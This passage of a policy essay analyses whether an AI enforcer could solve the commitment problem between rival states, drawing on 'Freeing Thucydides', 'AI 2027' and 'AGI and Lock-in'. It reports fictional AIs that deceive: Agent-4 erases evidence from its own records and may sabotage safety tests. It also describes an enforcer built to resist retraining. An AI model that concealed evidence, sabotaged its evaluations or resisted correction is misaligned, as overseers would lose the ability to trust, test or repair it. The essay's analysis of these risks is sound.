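But a lottery creates a new commitment problem. The loser gets nothing, while a war would still give it an expected 0.32 or 0.48, so it would rather fight than accept the result. The enforcer must therefore take control of the weapons before the draw.

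The essay allows one exception, for opponents who value each other's losses for their own sake. Suppose each state subtracts its rival's share from its own. The weaker state then scores 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 from the lottery and 0.32 − 0.48 = −0.16 from war, so it prefers war. Better odds for the weaker state would not help, because under this scoring any gain for one state is an equal loss for the other. The essay calls such extreme hostility fairly contrived. Milder hostility leaves room for a deal but reduces its benefit. If each state subtracted only half of its rival's share, the total gain from avoiding war would fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

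States might also disagree about who would win. If the stronger state puts its chance at 75 percent and the weaker puts its own at 60 percent, they expect 0.60 and 0.48 of the prize from war. These add up to more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies both. AI forecasters could help if each government trusted them not to favour the other.

### Handing over the weapons

Even a deal that both states prefer to war could collapse while they disarm. If the stronger state falls behind schedule and keeps more of its weapons, its chance of winning a war rises. At 80 percent, it would expect 0.64 from attacking (0.8 × 0.8), more than the 0.60 it gets from the deal. The weaker state would attack if its own chance of winning rose above 50 percent.

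How much imbalance the handover can tolerate depends on how destructive a war would be. The table assumes the deal gives the states 0.60 and 0.40.

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Stronger state's chance of victory at which neither side gains by attacking |
|---|---|
| 5% | 58% to 63% |
| 20% | 50% to 75% |
| 40% | 33% to 100% |

If AI made it possible to disarm a rival with little destruction, the two states would have to keep their forces balanced almost exactly throughout the handover. The gradual replacement of chips in *AI 2027* is meant to do this. Nuclear weapons, submarines and cyberweapons would be harder to exchange in equal steps, because each side would have to judge how much every step changed its chances.

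With the same figures, if war destroys a fifth of the prize and a surprise attack would raise the stronger state's chance of winning from 60 to 80 percent, that state would do better to attack than to begin the handover.

### Can AI systems construct the deal?

*Freeing Thucydides* rests on three premises: AI systems can construct such a deal, people will trust them, and the deal will be better than the alternatives. It leaves the details of construction to the AI systems and considers two main ways they could fail.

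According to the essay, if governments forbade their AI systems to bargain with a rival's, leaders could still negotiate directly or use other AI systems. Only a country that had already bound itself never to make deals would be unable to change its mind.

The other difficulty is that each side would have to know that nobody had sabotaged the enforcer or given it a hidden loyalty. This would be easy if the AI systems worked like the programs that can read each other's code. The essay accepts that real AI systems do not, but argues that many facts can be discovered and that large-scale deception is hard to hide. It also notes that people keep treaties and run legal systems without being able to inspect each other's minds.

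*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a follow-up scenario to *AI 2027*, is less optimistic. The American president orders the leading AI systems of two companies to test each other. One, Agent-4, is secretly hostile to its developers. It has already removed the most damaging evidence from its own records, and it points out everything suspicious the other has done. After a week and hundreds of tests, the human experts still find the results ambiguous. The government shuts Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

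*AI 2027* is fiction, but it identifies a real weakness in having AI systems vouch for one another, since the more skilful system may win the argument even if it is less honest. Politics would make this worse between rival states. In the scenario, American diplomats warn China that its AI is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can see the weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They agree to run tests designed by the American AI, and the Chinese AI passes, but it may have sabotaged the tests.

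### Would leaders trust the enforcer?

*Freeing Thucydides* does not consider human trust a great obstacle. It expects states to automate much of their armed forces and economies anyway, so leaders will already depend on AI systems for critical work. It also expects these systems to negotiate the deal and explain to their leaders why it is better than the alternative.

An AI's success in everyday work is limited evidence of how it would behave once it controlled the weapons, because a disloyal AI would also do its work well until then. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leaders distrust their AI at first but come to rely on it after it proves useful to the army and the government. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Shulman raised a related problem. If a government asked ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and the answer favoured the company, the government might reasonably doubt it. A leader who asked a military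 AI whether to put its successor in charge of the world's weapons would have even more reason to doubt the answer.

Evidence that AI is dangerous could make an agreement easier to reach but an AI enforcer harder to accept. Shulman suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if researchers could show that an AI was planning to take over, rival governments would have a strong reason to cooperate. Each would also know that the other had the same reason. But governments that had just seen this evidence would probably agree to restrict AI rather than arm it. The United States and China's 2026 statement on human involvement in military decisions also suggests that they would be reluctant to accept an AI enforcer.

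### How much risk is acceptable?

According to the essay, leaders do not need complete trust if the alternative is bad enough. In the lottery example, suppose there is a chance r that the enforcer is misaligned and leaves both states with nothing. The stronger state then expects 0.60 × (1 − r) from the deal and prefers it to war as long as r is below 20 percent. The weaker state has the same limit, which equals the share of the prize that war would destroy.

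But a hostile AI that held all the weapons could do much worse than leave both governments with nothing. If the weaker state considers this worse outcome as bad as winning the whole prize would be good, it expects 0.40 × (1 − r) − r from the deal, and the limit falls below 6 percent.

War may also be the wrong outcome to compare with an enforcer, because two rivals that do not build one might remain at peace while spending heavily on weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. The table shows the limits if this uneasy peace uses up 5 percent of each state's share.

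| What happens without the deal | Acceptable risk if a bad enforcer leaves both states with nothing | Acceptable risk for the weaker state if a bad enforcer is as bad as the prize is good |
|---|---|---|
| A war that destroys a fifth of the prize | 20% | 5.7% |
| An uneasy peace that costs 5% | 5% | 1.4% |

If the risk of preventive war is as low as Burdette and Demelash think, governments should demand a very reliable enforcer before giving up their weapons. A state that expected its rival to overwhelm it within months would accept a far less reliable one, but the rival would have less reason to offer it good terms.

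### One side may win first

*Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that faster technological change worsens the commitment problem but argues that it also increases the pressure to negotiate. If one state came close to a decisive advantage, others would try to bargain with it or threaten it while they still could.

A reader objected that higher stakes might instead lead to war, because without an agreement each side's fear of losing could become intolerable. Fear of losing is not enough to explain a choice to fight, because war is also a gamble. The weaker state in the example has a 60 percent chance of losing whether it fights or accepts the lottery, and it wins less if it fights. The objection is much stronger if attacking first improves a state's chances, or if nobody has yet built an enforcer that the state could accept instead of fighting.

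The same reader asked whether AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the risk that one actor would take everything. Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance that the states complete an acceptable deal and a 20 percent chance that one of them gains a decisive advantage first. The deal then has a one in three chance of coming first. If AI doubled both yearly chances, the deal's chance of coming first would still be one in three, and the outcome would only tend to come sooner. General progress in AI therefore favours a deal only if it helps negotiation and verification more than it helps weapons research.

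The essay leaves open how capable the AI systems would have to be. It suggests that "a billion saintly human-level AIs might suffice", but also says that designing the deal, verifying it and building trust could all take a long time, during which one side might win outright. An agreement to slow AI development could help if it delayed a decisive advantage while work on verification continued. Shulman thought losing a year or two would be worthwhile if people managed the change better as a result.

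### Would small agreements grow?

States could hand over their weapons gradually. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that small agreements will lead to larger ones, perhaps very quickly, because states would rather remove military force from their dispute permanently than leave themselves open to a later challenge. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and his co-authors similarly argue that a dominant power could first make its institutions stable for a few decades, then use that time to make them stable for centuries.

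Past agreements give mixed support to this prediction. The American states created a strong federal government, but it had to fight a civil war to keep them together. European Union members have cooperated more and more closely for decades, but they still have their own armies, and Britain left in 2020. The United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons through a series of treaties but never agreed to give them up.

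A growing state may also prefer a small agreement because it postpones the final one. Suppose a state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today and expects an 80 percent chance in five years. If the final settlement reflects military strength, the state gets a share of 0.60 by settling now and 0.80 by waiting. It would gladly sign a five-year agreement that kept the peace in the meantime. Its rival would want a final settlement immediately, but could get one only by credibly threatening to attack. The essay's prediction fits two states that are both unsure who will be stronger later much better than it fits a pair in which one is confident that its position will improve.

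### Passing the rules to a successor

An enforcer would need new machines as its chips wore out. Someone would also eventually design a more capable AI, so the enforcer would have to pass its rules to better successors or prevent anyone from building a rival.

Storing the rules would be easy, since computers can keep many identical copies of a file and correct small errors. Applying them to new situations would be harder. An AI that keeps learning might gradually change its goals or its interpretation of the treaty. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting fresh copies of the original AI for important decisions. Each copy would receive the facts in a different order, and the majority would decide. If each copy had an independent 5 percent chance of misreading a rule, a majority of five would be wrong only about 0.1 percent of the time. But voting would not correct a mistake that all the copies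 shared, such as one a saboteur had planted in the original.

Existing systems, possibly many of them, would also test each successor, which might be only slightly more capable than its testers. Still, even a low failure rate adds up. If the treaty had a 99.9 percent chance of surviving each change of system, it would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving 100 changes and a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000. The enforcer could avoid this risk by halting progress in AI, but people would then lose whatever benefits better AI could have brought.

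A more serious problem is that engineers could not correct a dangerous flaw in an enforcer that nobody can override. Consensus-1 resists retraining so that a new president cannot turn it against China, but the same resistance would block repairs. In the follow-up scenario, experts conclude that a hostile AI could probably protect its goals from further training, and the American government treats this as a reason to shut Agent-4 down. The designers of a treaty enforcer would deliberately give it the same ability.

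The enforcer could require both governments to approve any correction, as the chips require two signatures for new rules. A state that benefited from a flaw could then block the correction, and the two leaders could together rewrite the treaty in ways that harmed everyone else. Allowing either state to withdraw after a notice period would be safer only if the enforcer first returned the weapons in their original proportions. Otherwise, the state with more factories could rearm faster.

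### How long should the settlement last?

A temporary enforcer could solve the commitment problem if it lasted until the shift in power was over. But a fixed end date could bring the problem back. A state that expected to be much weaker when the agreement expired would have the same reason to fight beforehand as the declining state in the two-year example. States might therefore prefer a very long agreement even if none of them wanted to decide the distant future.

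*AGI and Lock-in* describes a middle course, in which an institution resists all change except through processes its founders endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Some permanence may be necessary even to keep a society open to change. Shulman gave the example of a democracy in which each election has a one-in-50 chance of producing a dictator, who programs AI police to preserve the dictatorship forever. It would have a 64 percent chance of falling within 50 elections and would almost certainly fall eventually. Plan A is more cautious because, as Rodriguez and Cox put it, it would keep "the whole thing reversible".

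A more enthusiastic commenter on *Freeing Thucydides* thought enforceable deals would weaken the kind of competition in which the most ruthless groups outgrow everyone else. The commenter also considered such deals one of the most likely ways for people to get most of what they want.

The essay itself is more cautious, because the settlement would reflect the distribution of power when the parties made it. If the United States and China agreed on a 60–40 split, countries without powerful AI or weapons would get only what those two chose to give them. A country that might have overtaken both within a century could lose its chance to do so. The parties could also extend the settlement beyond weapons, for example to stop cultural change they disliked.

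A deal between governments also wouldn't necessarily protect the people they govern. *Freeing Thucydides* warns that if AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent. Mass protests have sometimes succeeded because soldiers refused to fire on the crowd, but AI forces might not refuse.

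An enforcer would also have to watch for secret rearmament, and the same surveillance could be used to find dissidents. *AGI and Lock-in* considers the extreme case of a separate AI watching each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching eight billion people would have cost around $700 trillion a year, several times the world's economic output. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At the fastest rate, the annual cost would drop to about $2.3 trillion within ten years. Finnveden and his co-authors think far less surveillance would probably be enough, but the cost might not deter a government that wanted more.

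The treaty could forbid the enforcer from acting against citizens, or even require it to protect elections. The Chinese government would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that required elections, and an American president might refuse one that let an AI overrule the government at home. Two governments that mainly feared each other could more easily agree to leave domestic matters out of the treaty. Each government would then be safe from attack by the other, and its citizens would have only the protections they already had.
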